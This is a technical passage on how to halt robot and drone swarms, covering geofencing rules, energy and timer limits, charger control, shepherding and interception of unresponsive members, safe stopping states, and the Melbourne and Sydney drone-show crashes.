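A single command can pause a whole fleet. In a test near Bath, England, in May 2023, several of 638 drones flew out of formation on their way home. The pilot sent an emergency hold, and all of the drones held their positions, according to CHIRP's *Collision during swarming*, a summary of the AAIB's report. All of them also stayed inside the geofence. But when the swarm began to descend, the same drones left formation again, and the crew landed the fleet in order of altitude because they were worried about the batteries.

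In both cases, the drones followed paths that a central computer had planned and didn't coordinate with their neighbours, so the accidents are evidence about fences and stopping a whole fleet, but not about swarm coordination.

### Rules on geofencing in 2026

British guidance requires an automatic fence for rotary-wing swarms. In the United States, Part 107, the main rule for small drones, mostly limits how people may fly rather than prescribing equipment. The Orlando show flew under Part 107 with a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can attach conditions to waivers.

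A new US rule, Part 108, will cover drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. A fence matters more for these drones because nobody is watching them. The proposed version of the rule provides for data services that include conformance monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. This monitoring checks whether a drone is following its planned flight, but a drone that has stopped responding to commands would need something on board to act on the result.

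The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for government review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so it is still unclear whether US operators will have to fit a geofence, and whether it would have to be independent of the autopilot.

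## Energy limits

A drone that has stopped responding to messages and crossed its geofence still comes down when its battery runs out. An attacker who reprograms the controller can't add energy to the battery, so this limit still works when every safeguard that relies on software, radio or position has failed, although it works slowly.

### How far a full battery goes

If a robot stores energy E, uses power P and moves at speed v, it can travel

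D = (E/P) × v

before it runs out. Suppose the quadcopter in the running example has a 40 Wh battery and uses 120 W. That gives the 20 minutes of flight assumed so far and, at 8 m/s, a distance of 9.6 km, or 160 times the width of the buffer. Even if it develops the fault halfway through the flight, it can still travel 4.8 km.

An attacker could get further by choosing the most efficient speed. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) combines models of propellers, motors and batteries, checked against real flights. It estimates that the DJI Mavic 3, a camera drone, stays up longest at 7.75 m/s, flying for 48 minutes and covering 22.5 km. At 13.1 m/s it flies for only 40 minutes but covers 32 km. If the same ratio holds for the running example, the drone could fly 13.7 km instead of 9.6 km. A 15-knot tailwind would add even more, carrying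 the drone another 9.3 km in 20 minutes.

A multicopter can't make its battery last longer by hovering. According to Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, hovering takes about 9% more power than slow forward flight, in which air moving across the propellers gives them extra lift.

A drone can save energy by landing. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's test drone needs 130 W to hover, while a typical onboard computer uses less than 10 W. At 10 W, a full 40 Wh battery would keep a landed drone's computer running for four hours. A compromised drone could send false messages all that time, or wait on a roof for two hours and then fly another 4.8 km. Because the battery limits a drone's total flight time but not when it flies, an operator who has waited 20 minutes can't assume that a missing drone has run out of energy.

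### Robots that idle or recharge

Ground robots use no energy to hold themselves up, so they can stand still for a long time. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) simulates wheeled robots that use half as much power with their motors off as at full speed. That ratio is an assumption, and a real robot that also switched off most of its electronics could last much longer.

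Small ground robots in active use typically run for an hour or more. The Jasmine micro-robots in *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (2011) run for nearly 1.25 hours on one charge. *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (2012) estimates from measured currents that its robots can work separately for about 1 to 3 hours, depending on the battery pack. At 5 cm/s, the speed of an e-puck, a robot covers only 225 m in 1.25 hours.

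If a robot also collects energy at an average rate H, for example from solar cells, its running time becomes

T = E/(P − H)

and if H is at least as large as P, it never runs out.

Solar cells hardly help a multicopter in flight. The Mavic 3 has a surface area of about 215 cm². Covering that area with 20% efficient cells would supply about 4 W in full sun, but the drone needs almost 90 W to stay up, so the cells would add only two or three minutes of flight. On the ground, the same cells could refill its battery in about 17 hours of full sun if its electronics were in sleep mode. A runaway drone with solar cells could therefore keep making 48-minute flights until somebody found it.

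A small floating sensor robot with a solar panel might never run out of energy. A panel 20 cm square might average 1 W over day and night, so a robot that needs only half a watt would keep running until something broke.

Robots that drive to a charger can also run indefinitely. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory of small wheeled robots that outside researchers can experiment on over the internet. In three tests with three robots each, lasting 140, 148 and 240 minutes, the robots recharged themselves 408 times. People had to step in only three times, always because a robot's software had frozen.

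In *Continuous Sculpting* (2024), a swarm of ground robots held a shape for over 30 minutes while its members took turns leaving for a charging station. One robot left and another arrived every 12 seconds, and each robot completed the cycle four or five times. In a simulation of the same method, the swarm kept this up for more than an hour.

A swarm can also keep operating beyond the life of its batteries if people support it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports a military field test in which a swarm of air and ground robots operated for 3.5 hours per run, with up to 174 robots active at once. Crews repaired robots on site and kept others on standby. A swarm like this stops when people stop supplying it, but an uncrewed charging station would need its own way to withhold power from the robots.

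Many swarm researchers would like to remove the energy limit. *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (Volpe, Araújo et al., 2024) argues that applications of robot swarms "should not be limited to battery lifetime" and suggests better solar cells and collective energy management. Without the energy limit, swarms would be more useful, but operators would lose the only stopping method that needs no working safeguard on the robot.

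### Loading only the energy a mission needs

An operator can shorten the longest possible flight by giving each drone less energy. Patnaik, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight*, provide a simple way to calculate how much it needs. A multicopter of mass m that flies a distance L at its most efficient speed uses

E = CmL

where C is a constant for that design. They tested this outdoors on a quadcopter and an eight-rotor drone with different loads. C came to about 8 joules per metre per kilogram for both. Their 3.58 kg quadcopter therefore needs at least 28 J per metre, or 39 Wh for a 5 km flight.

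The same formula, L = E/(Cm), gives the furthest an attacker could fly in still air, because it assumes the most energy-efficient speed. The operator should use the drone's empty mass in this calculation, because an attacker can drop the cargo. Patnaik and colleagues loaded their quadcopter to a total mass of 5.17 kg. Dropping that load in flight would increase its remaining range by 44%.

Halving the size of a drone's battery cuts its range by less than half, because the drone also becomes lighter. If 1 kg of the 3.58 kg drone is battery, halving the battery leaves 58% of the range. Charging the original battery only halfway leaves 50%, but anyone with a charger can undo that restriction.

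The drone also needs a reserve to land safely. In the running example, the 30-second descent uses about 1 Wh. Allowing another minute for wind or a second attempt brings the reserve to 3 Wh. A drone on a five-minute mission then takes off with 13 Wh and can fly for 6.5 minutes.

With rationing, this drone can travel 3.1 km instead of 9.6 km if an attacker takes over at the start. That is a useful reduction, but 3.1 km is still about 50 times the width of the buffer. Even the energy for a normal landing is enough to carry the drone across the buffer, so rationing alone can't keep it inside.

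### A timer on the power supply

A hardware timer between the battery and the motors can cut the power after a fixed time, however much energy is left. It works like a mission-long lease that nobody can renew in flight. The timer needs the same protection from the main controller as a lease chip does.

Such a timer works in some cases where a limited battery doesn't. It keeps counting while a compromised drone waits on a roof, and it also limits robots with solar cells or access to a charger. With a one-hour timer, a ground robot moving at 5 cm/s can travel at most 180 m. An energy meter that cuts the power after a set number of watt-hours would be less suitable, because an idle robot could take days to use that much energy.

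Until its timer runs out, a compromised robot can do whatever its hardware allows. A drone with a 6.5-minute timer can still fly 3.1 km, or further at a higher speed, and then fall on whatever is below. A healthy drone needs a warning at least 30 seconds before the cut-off in the running example, and preferably 90. It also needs enough charge left to use that time, so the timer can't replace the energy reserve.

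Something has to restart the timer between missions. If a robot can restart it by docking, a compromised robot can too. Requiring a person to turn a key avoids this problem, but the swarm can then no longer operate unattended.

### Chargers that can refuse a robot

The chargers for a swarm that recharges itself usually share a power supply that someone can switch off. After that, each robot has at most one charge left, which lasts 1.25 hours for the Jasmine robots.

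Chargers can also stop robots by not releasing them. In *Continuous Sculpting*, each robot returned to the station about every seven minutes. If the station had held every robot that arrived, all the robots would have left the shape within about seven minutes, as long as they kept following their routine.

To refuse individual robots, a charger needs a way to identify the ones it may serve. It could send each robot a random number, have a protected chip on the robot sign it, and switch on the power only if the signature belongs to a robot on the operator's current list. A reprogrammed robot would still pass this check, which verifies only identity, so the charger should also require recent audit tokens or fresh permission from the operator.

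Published charging systems aim mainly at reliability. *Collective Energy Foraging* describes Jasmine robots that look for a signal from a free slot, drive up and connect, and it mentions no check on whether they are allowed to charge. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes a more centralized system, in which the laboratory's software returns robots to the chargers after each experiment and assigns charged ones to the next user.

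If the chargers don't supply power to a compromised robot, it can keep running on its remaining charge and look for energy elsewhere. Some robots share power when they join together, so a compromised one might draw energy from a healthy neighbour. It could also stay in a charging slot and stop others from charging. At the Jasmine station, a docked robot's body blocks the signal that marks the slot as free, so other robots wouldn't try to use it.

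If a charger turns a drone away only on arrival, the drone may have too little energy left to land anywhere else. The charger should either let the drone land and withhold power, or refuse it by radio while it can still reach another site and has at least 30 seconds of energy left to descend.

### The landmine standard

Landmines offer a precedent for devices that must stop working without a command. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, allows at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and at most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the "irreversible exhaustion" of an essential component, such as a battery.

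The two mechanisms together have to satisfy

(share that fail to self-destruct) × (share of those that also fail to deactivate) ≤ 1/1,000

If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most 1% of the mines that remain. Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 could survive the first 30 days, and one of those could still work after 120 days. Neither mechanism has to be extremely reliable, but they mustn't fail for the same reason. If a shared defect made the backup fail in 5% of the surviving mines, five in 1,000 would still work. Battery exhaustion is a good backup because it needs no trigger mechanism. A dead battery that prevents a mine from destroying itself also disables a fuze that needs electricity.

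The standard has large gaps. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines don't have to meet it inside fenced and guarded areas. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with no numerical limit. States could also postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The United Nations' record of the treaty's status, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 107 parties and an entry-into-force date of December 1998.

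The best public evidence on performance in the field comes from the 1991 Gulf War, before the treaty existed. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The military claimed that 99.99% of such mines destroy themselves, which would have left about 12. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977. The failure rates in the report vary widely:

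| Basis | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Military's claim | 0.01% |
| Mines found in one Kuwaiti sector, out of all those used | 1.7% |
| Army field manual | 2–5% |
| Army study of one anti-tank type | Over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuze |

The Department of Defense objected that the report confused landmines with other unexploded weapons and so implied too high a failure rate. Such confusion doesn't explain the 1,977 mines, because the contractor counted mines separately from about 118,000 other duds. The count does include 746 mines of one type, although the military said it had fired only 432 of that type. But even without those 746, the count would be about 100 times what the claimed reliability implies.

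These figures don't show that the mines would have exceeded the one-in-1,000 limit, because a mine that fails to self-destruct may also be unable to work. In one later test, 66 of 564 mines failed, but at least 24 of those had never armed. The military said that tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground had left none live. Conditions there may have been easier, as field manuals warn that reliability drops on sand, hillsides and snow. For a swarm, tests in realistic conditions would be much better evidence than a manufacturer's figure.

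A drone with an empty battery can't fly, but any explosive or chemical it carries remains dangerous. Mines can also remain dangerous after their batteries run out. According to GAO, clearance workers believed that some mines exploded without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat.

A swarm could copy the treaty's two-layer design for mines, with a lease that fails in at most 10% of robots and a separate hardware timer that fails in at most 1% of the robots whose lease has failed. Even if both failed in only one robot in 1,000, a swarm of 100 drones would have almost a 10% chance that at least one kept flying. That drone could travel for kilometres, whereas a faulty mine usually stays where it landed. An attacker might also defeat both safeguards, which the treaty's figures don't account for.

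An ordinary drone battery wouldn't meet the treaty's definition of self-deactivation either, because it can be recharged. An operator who wanted a permanent stop could fit a non-rechargeable battery or a fuse that blows when the mission time runs out. Each drone would then need a new part before it could fly again.

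## Influencing or intercepting members that ignore commands

A robot that takes no commands, has no working cut-off and has plenty of battery left may still be running its normal program. If so, it reacts to neighbours and obstacles, and other robots can use those reactions to move or stop it. If it reacts to nothing, something has to stop it physically.

Whether a robot still reacts depends on what has failed. A drone that has lost its link to the operator may still receive its neighbours' broadcasts. But if a drone relies on those broadcasts to avoid its neighbours and its receiver has failed, it will detect neither a stop command nor a robot sent to turn it round.

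### Steering from within

A few robots that have information about where to go, called informed robots, can steer a group that lacks it. The same effect can be harmful, since it also lets one drone with a jammed throttle bring a whole flock to its own speed.

Sion, Reina and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Robot Swarm Aggregation through a Minority of Informed Robots*, simulated 100 wheeled robots in a circular arena 19.2 m across. The arena had two resting sites, one black and one white, each 4 m across. The robots wandered at random at 10 cm/s and followed these rules:

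1. An ordinary robot that enters either site stops there.
2. Every two seconds, it counts the robots resting within 0.8 m. If there are n of them, it leaves with probability 0.5e^(−2.25n).
3. An informed robot stops only at the site it prefers, and never leaves.

The second rule makes a robot much more likely to stay where others are already resting:

| Resting neighbours | Chance of leaving at each check | Average stay |
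|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 seconds |
| 1 | 5.3% | 38 seconds |
| 2 | 0.56% | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 0.06% | 57 minutes |
| 5 | 0.0007% | 3.6 days |

Informed robots therefore steer the others just by staying put. This works even though the ordinary robots can't tell which of their neighbours are informed. With about 30 informed robots in the swarm of 100, the swarm divided between the sites in roughly the same ratio as the informed robots. Without any informed robots, it usually gathered at one site or the other by chance.

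*On self-organised aggregation dynamics in swarms of robots with informed robots* (Firat, Ferrante and colleagues, 2019) tested swarms in which all the informed robots preferred the black site. When 30% of the robots were informed, more than 90 of the 100 robots ended up there in all 200 runs. Swarms of 20 and 50 needed only 20%. That is a lot of control for a minority, but up to nine robots could still have been wandering, and an operator trying to halt a swarm would count those as missed stops.

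The required share can also be much higher than 30%. When Firat and colleagues put values from cockroach experiments into a mathematical model of the same process, about 80% of the group had to be informed. Informing more robots doesn't always help, though. In an arena with two black sites, swarms of 100 robots with over 70% informed tended to split between the sites, so an operator should choose a single gathering place.

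To halt a swarm this way, the robots that received the stop command would go to the gathering place and rest, and the others would join them as they came across it. A minority can bring the swarm to rest only if the designer has programmed the robots, before the mission, to rest beside other robots. A robot with a broken receiver that counts its neighbours by radio would count none and leave after four seconds on average. Counting them by sight would avoid this.

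Speed is another problem. Sion and colleagues ran each trial for more than eight hours. The swarms may have settled well before the end, but finding a site by wandering is unlikely to suit a quadcopter with 20 minutes of battery.

Compromised robots can use the same method. Suppose 30 obedient robots rest at the black site and 10 compromised ones settle at the white site. If the swarm divides in the same ratio, about 25 robots end up at the white site, 15 of them healthy. The compromised robots can also drive away at any time, because the method doesn't switch them off.

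### Steering from outside

In shepherding, one or more helper robots move a group by approaching it, as a dog moves sheep. The group needs no instructions, only a tendency to keep away from the helper. To push a group towards a goal, the helper goes to a point behind it:

P = C − (R + d)u

Here C is the centre of the group, R is the distance from C to the outermost member, d is a safety gap, and u is the direction from C to the goal. The helper recalculates P as the group moves.

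*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, November 2026) tested how well people can direct such a helper. In virtual reality, 24 participants had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated flock members into a pen. Each participant steered the helper with a joystick in some trials. In others, they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and the helper worked out its own path. Participants tried both methods on a tight flock and a loose one.

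Participants penned about 20 members on average with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated the buttons as less work (9.66 versus 11.87 on a 21-point scale), but 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two.

The "stop" button stops only the helper. The flock keeps moving under its own rules, and members close to the helper still move away from it. In the task, members disappeared as soon as they entered the pen, but real drones would still be flying, so the helper would have to hold them there until their batteries ran out or somebody caught them. With the better method, about five of the 25 members were still outside the pen when time ran out.

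Loose flocks were harder to pen, partly because they broke into smaller groups. The software ignored groups of one or two when it calculated the flock's centre, because a single stray could otherwise pull the helper out of position. This makes sense for moving a flock, but the strays may be the robots an operator most needs to stop.

Larger swarms need more helpers, but not proportionally more. *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems* (Lama and di Bernardo, 2023) simulated targets that don't flock together. The number of helpers needed to herd 99% of them grew with the square root of the number of targets, so four times as many targets needed only twice as many helpers. This is because helpers work along the edge of the group, while the targets fill its whole area.

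This saving disappears if the targets are too sparse for the helpers' sensors. A helper finds distant targets by going from one to the next, and loses them if they are farther apart than its sensors can reach. In Lama and di Bernardo's simulations, herding targets below a certain density took more helpers than the square-root rule predicts. Doubling the width of the area quadruples the number of targets needed to stay above that density. A few targets scattered over a wide area may therefore be harder to round up than a dense swarm. The simulated helpers were also slightly faster than a fleeing target, which an operator can't count on if both are the same model of drone.

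Herding assumes that every member moves away from the helper. Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026), in *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, simulated groups of 46 in which some members approached it instead. A helper that could only herd failed to deliver the whole group if any members followed it, and one that could only lead failed if any fled. A helper that led when the nearest member was approaching, and herded otherwise, delivered the whole group whatever the mixture. It succeeded even when members switched between fleeing and following at random, though frequent switching made it much slower.

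Members that don't react to the helper at all are a more serious obstacle. Fujioka, Ogura and Wakamiya (2022), in *Shepherding Heterogeneous Flock with Model-Based Discrimination*, simulated one helper and 20 targets, using a standard method in which the helper always goes after the target farthest from the goal. When some targets were neither repelled by the helper nor attracted to their neighbours, the method brought fewer than 13% of the normal targets to the goal, because the helper kept chasing a target it couldn't move.

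One solution is for a helper that herds the swarm to predict where each target should be if it is behaving normally, and to give up on those that repeatedly turn up somewhere else. This delivered more than 63% of the normal targets, whichever reactions the abnormal ones lacked. The helper leaves the unresponsive members behind, so the method only sorts a swarm into robots that a helper can herd and robots that somebody has to intercept.

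### Interception as a planning problem

*Multi-Robot Dynamic Swarm Disablement* (Fogler and Agmon, 2022) examines how a small team of robots should intercept a large swarm, using the example of locusts crossing a field. The locusts all fly straight ahead at the same constant speed, and a central planner is given this information along with every locust's starting position. The robots are faster than the locusts, and each disables any locust that comes within a distance d.

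The planner is designed to minimize the total distance that the locusts travel inside the field, which represents the damage they do. Finding the best route for robots that chase locusts one by one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Fogler and Agmon therefore have the robots form a line across the swarm's path.

An interceptor can catch a runaway quadcopter sooner by approaching from in front than by chasing it from behind. Suppose the interceptor flies at 16 m/s and the quadcopter at 8 m/s, and they start 100 m apart. From behind, the interceptor closes the gap at 8 m/s, and the quadcopter flies another 100 m before the interceptor catches it. From in front, the gap closes at 24 m/s, and the quadcopter flies only 33 m.

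A line of k robots blocks the swarm completely if 2dk is at least the swarm's width. If each robot covers 5 m on either side, 25 robots can block a swarm 250 m wide. The planner then has to decide where to put the line. If the far edge of the field is at b, locust i starts at yᵢ, and a line at h catches n(h) locusts, the total damage is

D(h) = Σ(b − yᵢ) − n(h) × (b − h)

The sum is the damage if nobody intervenes, and the last term is the damage the line prevents. Suppose the field is 300 m long and 100 locusts are crossing it. A line at 100 m that catches 80 of them prevents 80 × 200 = 16,000 m of travel. A line at 150 m gives the robots time to get into position and catch all 100, but prevents only 100 × 150 = 15,000 m. The planner therefore selects the first line, even though 20 locusts get past it.

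That choice makes sense for protecting crops but is poor for halting a swarm, because a single drone that gets through can fly for kilometres. An operator would want to minimize the number that escape, or at least add a heavy penalty for each escape.

Fogler and Agmon compared three kinds of blocking line with two chasing methods in simulation. One chasing method repeatedly matched each robot with one locust. The other assigned each robot a cluster of locusts and always sent it to the nearest locust in that cluster. Most tests used 300 locusts and robots that moved twice as fast as the locusts.

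With few locusts, chasing worked about as well as blocking, and better than a line that stayed in one place. As the swarm grew, the blocking lines did increasingly better. They took almost the same time however many locusts there were, while the chases took longer. Damage was lowest when each robot swept its own strip of the field. This method and a single line that moved back and forth both caught every locust, but the fixed line let some through. When there were too few robots to block the whole width, the lines still prevented more damage than chasing did against large swarms, but they missed a growing share of the locusts.

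Robots that move unpredictably need a ring around them instead of a line. Maymon and Agmon (2020), in *Multi-Robot Containment and Disablement*, worked out how many robots this takes. If neighbouring robots' ranges overlap by x, a ring of length ℓ needs

k = ℓ/(2d − x)

robots, rounded up. Without any overlap, a robot that moved inwards would open a gap. With overlap, every second robot can move inwards by 2√(dx − x²/4), then the others follow, until the ring has closed.

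For a swarm of 100 quadcopters inside a circle of 125 m radius, with d = 5 m and x = 2 m, the ring needs 99 robots. This is four times as many as the line needs, because the swarm's direction is unknown. Larger swarms need fewer ring robots per quadcopter, and 10,000 quadcopters at the same density would need 982. These figures assume the swarm moves in two dimensions, but drones can fly over a ring unless more robots cover the space above it.

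If there aren't enough robots for a full ring, some members escape. In 8,000 simulated runs with 10 to 50 robots and 100 randomly moving locusts, Maymon and Agmon found that fewer escaped when the robots spiralled inwards than when they went straight to their places in a smaller ring. Faster locusts escaped the spiral more often.

### Members that try to get away

Unlike a deaf robot, a compromised one may detect that someone is trying to catch it, and can then break the assumptions behind these plans. It can turn round before it reaches a blocking line, or appear to respond to a helper until it detects a gap. Strömbom and colleagues' helper coped with members that switched at random, but a member that switches at the worst possible moment is a harder test.

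Chipade, Marella and Panagou (2021), in *Aerial Swarm Defense by StringNet Herding*, describe defending drones that form a closed ring around hostile ones and guide them to a safe area. Their earlier design assumed that the hostile swarm would stay together. *Multi-Swarm Herding* (2020) considers attackers that split into groups when they sense the defenders, which forces the defenders to split up too. Each group of attackers then needs its own ring, and surrounding the same number of drones with several small rings takes more robots than using one large ring.

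Herding also fails against attackers that don't avoid collisions. *Aerial Swarm Defense using Interception and Herding Strategies* (Chipade and Panagou) therefore combines herding for attackers that avoid risk with interception for those that don't.

Interceptors need to be in the right place early, especially if the runaway robot can exceed its normal speed. *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation that slower defenders can catch faster attackers if they are already spread around the place they are protecting. The method assigns each defender at most one attacker and assumes that defenders outnumber attackers. When defenders don't outnumber attackers, the defence takes longer. In the model in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), a few extra attackers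 at first have little effect on the time needed to stop them all, but beyond a certain number, that time grows in proportion to the number of attackers.

An attacker could also use these methods against a healthy swarm, using a helper robot to drive it away from its task without breaking into any of its members. In *Spatial Consensus-Prevention in Robotic Swarms*, Cohen and Agmon study how a few outside agents can keep a flock from ever agreeing on a direction. Signed messages can't prevent such attacks, because a robot has to avoid every obstacle, including those that send no messages.

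## What robots do when they stop, singly and in large numbers

A robot that obeys a stop command, or loses its permission to run, still needs something safe to do next. A wheeled robot on level ground can just switch off its motors, but a quadcopter that does so falls. The main options for a flying robot are:

| Safe state | What has to work | Who or what is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Motors off | The power cut | Anyone below or a little way ahead |
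| Hold position | Motors, positioning, battery | Drones close behind, and people below once the battery runs low |
| Land in place | Motors, height measurement | People and drones directly below |
| Return to base | Motors, positioning, battery, a clear route | Other returning drones, and people at the base |
| Controlled crash | Some steering, an empty place to aim for | The drone, and anyone who has to recover it |

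Switching off the motors needs the fewest working parts, but the switch has to be in the right circuit. Marshall and Everson explain that the rotors of the Army's test drone kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds because its kill switch cuts power only to the flight controller, while the circuits that drive the motors have their own supply. If the rotors kept a quadcopter in the air that long at 8 m/s, it would travel 20 m before it began to fall and another 28 m while falling from a height of 60 m, though without a flight controller it would probably tip over sooner. Cutting the motors' own power cable, as NASA did, avoids the delay.

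Marshall and Everson call their method a "hard kill", because the drone can't recover even if the operator restores the power. They would prefer a "soft kill", which leaves the drone unable to keep flying but able to make a controlled landing.

Holding position gives the operator time, but a multicopter can do so only until its battery runs low. Landing in place is more permanent, but its safety depends on what is underneath. Mejias and Roberts explain in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that to choose a better site, a drone has to recognise people and obstacles, compare the places it can reach and fly to one, possibly while faulty. Many small drones don't carry the sensors for this.

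A drone can also try these options in turn. The show drones that crashed in Melbourne in 2023 had a geofence that first commanded a straying drone to return, then shut down its motors if it stayed outside. For a serious fault, the crew planned to order the drone home, then fly it by hand, and finally put it down in the water.

### Room to stop behind a neighbour

Suppose one drone follows another at speed v. The one in front brakes at a₁, and the one behind starts braking τ seconds later at a₂. If the follower's brakes are no stronger than the leader's, the gap between them has to be at least

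gap = vτ + v²/2a₂ − v²/2a₁

Two quadcopters flying at 8 m/s with equal brakes and a delay of 1 second need 8 m between them. If the follower carries a load and can brake at only 4 m/s², they need 10.7 m. If the leader hits something and stops dead, a follower with normal brakes needs its full stopping distance of 13.3 m. Position errors of 3 m on each drone could add 6 m. The spacing of about 27.5 m in the simulations by Balázs and colleagues is enough for all of these cases.

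Show drones fly much closer together. The Melbourne drones came within about 1.5 m of each other and had no sensors to avoid collisions. If two such drones fly in line at 3 m/s and the front drone receives a hold command half a second before the rear one, the rear drone closes that gap before it starts to stop.

Drones flying at different heights can also collide when they stop. A drone that loses power keeps moving forwards as it falls, so it can hit a lower neighbour that was not in its flight path. Even a gentle landing in place fails if one drone is directly above another, because the upper drone lands on the lower one.

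### Landing a hundred drones

Sending the whole swarm home brings all the drones to the same place at once. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied this problem for a US military research programme. Satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 m for each drone, yet the software let two drones come within 2 m of each other. A drone that couldn't find a clear path had to hover while it looked for one, which used up its battery.

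In simulations of one training site, the number of new blockages rose between minutes 14 and 19, when drones were returning because they had finished their tasks or were low on battery. In a real exercise with 74 vehicles, most drones had returned within 15 minutes, and the logs show just one new blockage between minutes 10 and 15. Those drones returned at different times and for different reasons, whereas a stop command would send them all back together.

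The number of landing places sets a limit on how quickly a swarm can come down. If each landing occupies a pad for t seconds, N drones on m pads need

landing time = Nt/m

A quadcopter takes 30 seconds to descend from 60 m at 2 m/s. If only one drone can descend over each pad at a time, a swarm of 100 needs 50 minutes to land on a single pad, more than twice the flight time of a full battery. If the drones have five minutes of charge left, they need at least ten pads, and somebody has to clear each pad between landings.

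Fixed-wing aircraft need a runway as well. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019) describes a field test in which 21 fixed-wing drones landed one by one, about 22 seconds apart on average. At that rate, 100 would take about 36 minutes. Those drones can fly for about an hour, so all 100 could land if the stop came early enough in the flight.

Drones that have to wait can circle. *Real-Time Stochastic Optimal Control for Multi-agent Quadrotor Systems* (2015) describes a method for moving drones into an evenly spaced ring from any starting positions. Its outdoor tests used two or three drones. A ring of 125 m radius has room for only 28 drones at a spacing of 27.5 m, so the running example would need four rings at different heights. Waiting drones would also need extra battery reserves, which is why Brown and Adams decided against holding areas for their own swarm.

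A central computer can reduce the waiting by giving each drone its own start time. *A Time-efficient Prioritised Scheduling Algorithm to Optimise Initial Flock Formation of Drones* (2025) does this for drones that fly in straight lines to their places in a formation, and its schedules avoided all collisions in simulations of up to 5,000 drones. Running the same schedule backwards should bring the drones home safely if every drone is where the computer expects it to be, but it is of little use to a drone that wind has pushed off course or that can't receive its start time.

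Decentralized methods need less information. Brown and Adams describe earlier work in which robots wait for random periods near a crowded target, and a later version that adds separate lanes for arriving and leaving. *SafeSwarm* (2025) uses trial and error to train drones to land. In simulation, they landed successfully 95% of the time on a stationary platform and 80% on a moving one. If 100 drones each had an independent 95% chance of landing safely, about five would fail, and the chance that all 100 would land safely would be 0.6%.

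A special port could also speed up landing. Fujikura, Tadakuma and colleagues built one that lets drones land in quick succession, ideally 7.5 times faster than vertical landing (*Hundred Drones Land in a Minute*, 2020). A drone has to arrive within 27 cm of the right position and no faster than 1.9 m/s, so a drone with poor positioning would miss the port.

In an emergency, it is probably better for each drone to land near where it is. It could descend once the space below is clear, moving sideways first if another drone has already landed there. The lowest drones would then land first without needing a schedule. This works only over ground or water that the operator has kept empty.

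### Melbourne, July 2023

On the evening of 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* gives the most detailed account. Each drone followed a script of timed waypoints and took commands from one ground computer, so the fleet wasn't a decentralized swarm. But the accident shows what can happen when an entire fleet tries to enter the same safe state.

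The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 m/s. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 m/s on the ground, and the pilot pointed out that they hadn't measured the wind at the height of the show. The drones took off into ten layers of 50, and the accident unfolded within about two minutes:

- At 18:30:42, the copilot noticed that more than 50 drones were out of position.
- At 18:31:11, the fleet automatically began moving out over the water, where the wind reached 18.5 m/s. Drones in the upper layers dropped into lower ones.
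- At 18:31:43, the pilot ordered the fleet to hold position, but hadn't selected any drones to receive the command.
- At 18:31:48, a second hold command reached every drone that was still connected.
- At 18:32:24, the pilot told the copilot to shut down the motors of a drone that was flying away.
- Between 18:32:30 and 18:32:50, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones.

The drones received the hold command, and most were still trying to hold position when they sank into the harbour. Their motors were at full power, and some had tilted as far as 53° against the wind, an angle at which only 60% of a drone's thrust points upwards. A drone that stayed level and drifted with the wind could have kept its height, but at 18.5 m/s it would have drifted 555 m during a 30-second descent.

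The pilot had few good alternatives by then. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, ordering the whole fleet to return would probably have caused many collisions. The best chance to stop was earlier, while the drones were still hovering over the launch site. The ground computer was already displaying a wind speed above the limit, but it gave no alarm, and neither pilot knew the display existed.

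The wind also pushed at least 11 drones through the geofence and made the exclusion zone too small. The crew had left 47 to 54 m between the geofence and a public jetty, although the company's rules required at least 70 m. The ATSB calculated that a wind of twice the limit would have required more than 100 m. Nobody was hurt, and divers recovered 236 drones.

### Sydney, May 2026

On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off for a show over Cockle Bay in Sydney. During the performance, some left formation and came down. The operator, Skymagic, lost 89 drones. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove, 2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. This fleet was also flying centrally prepared choreography.

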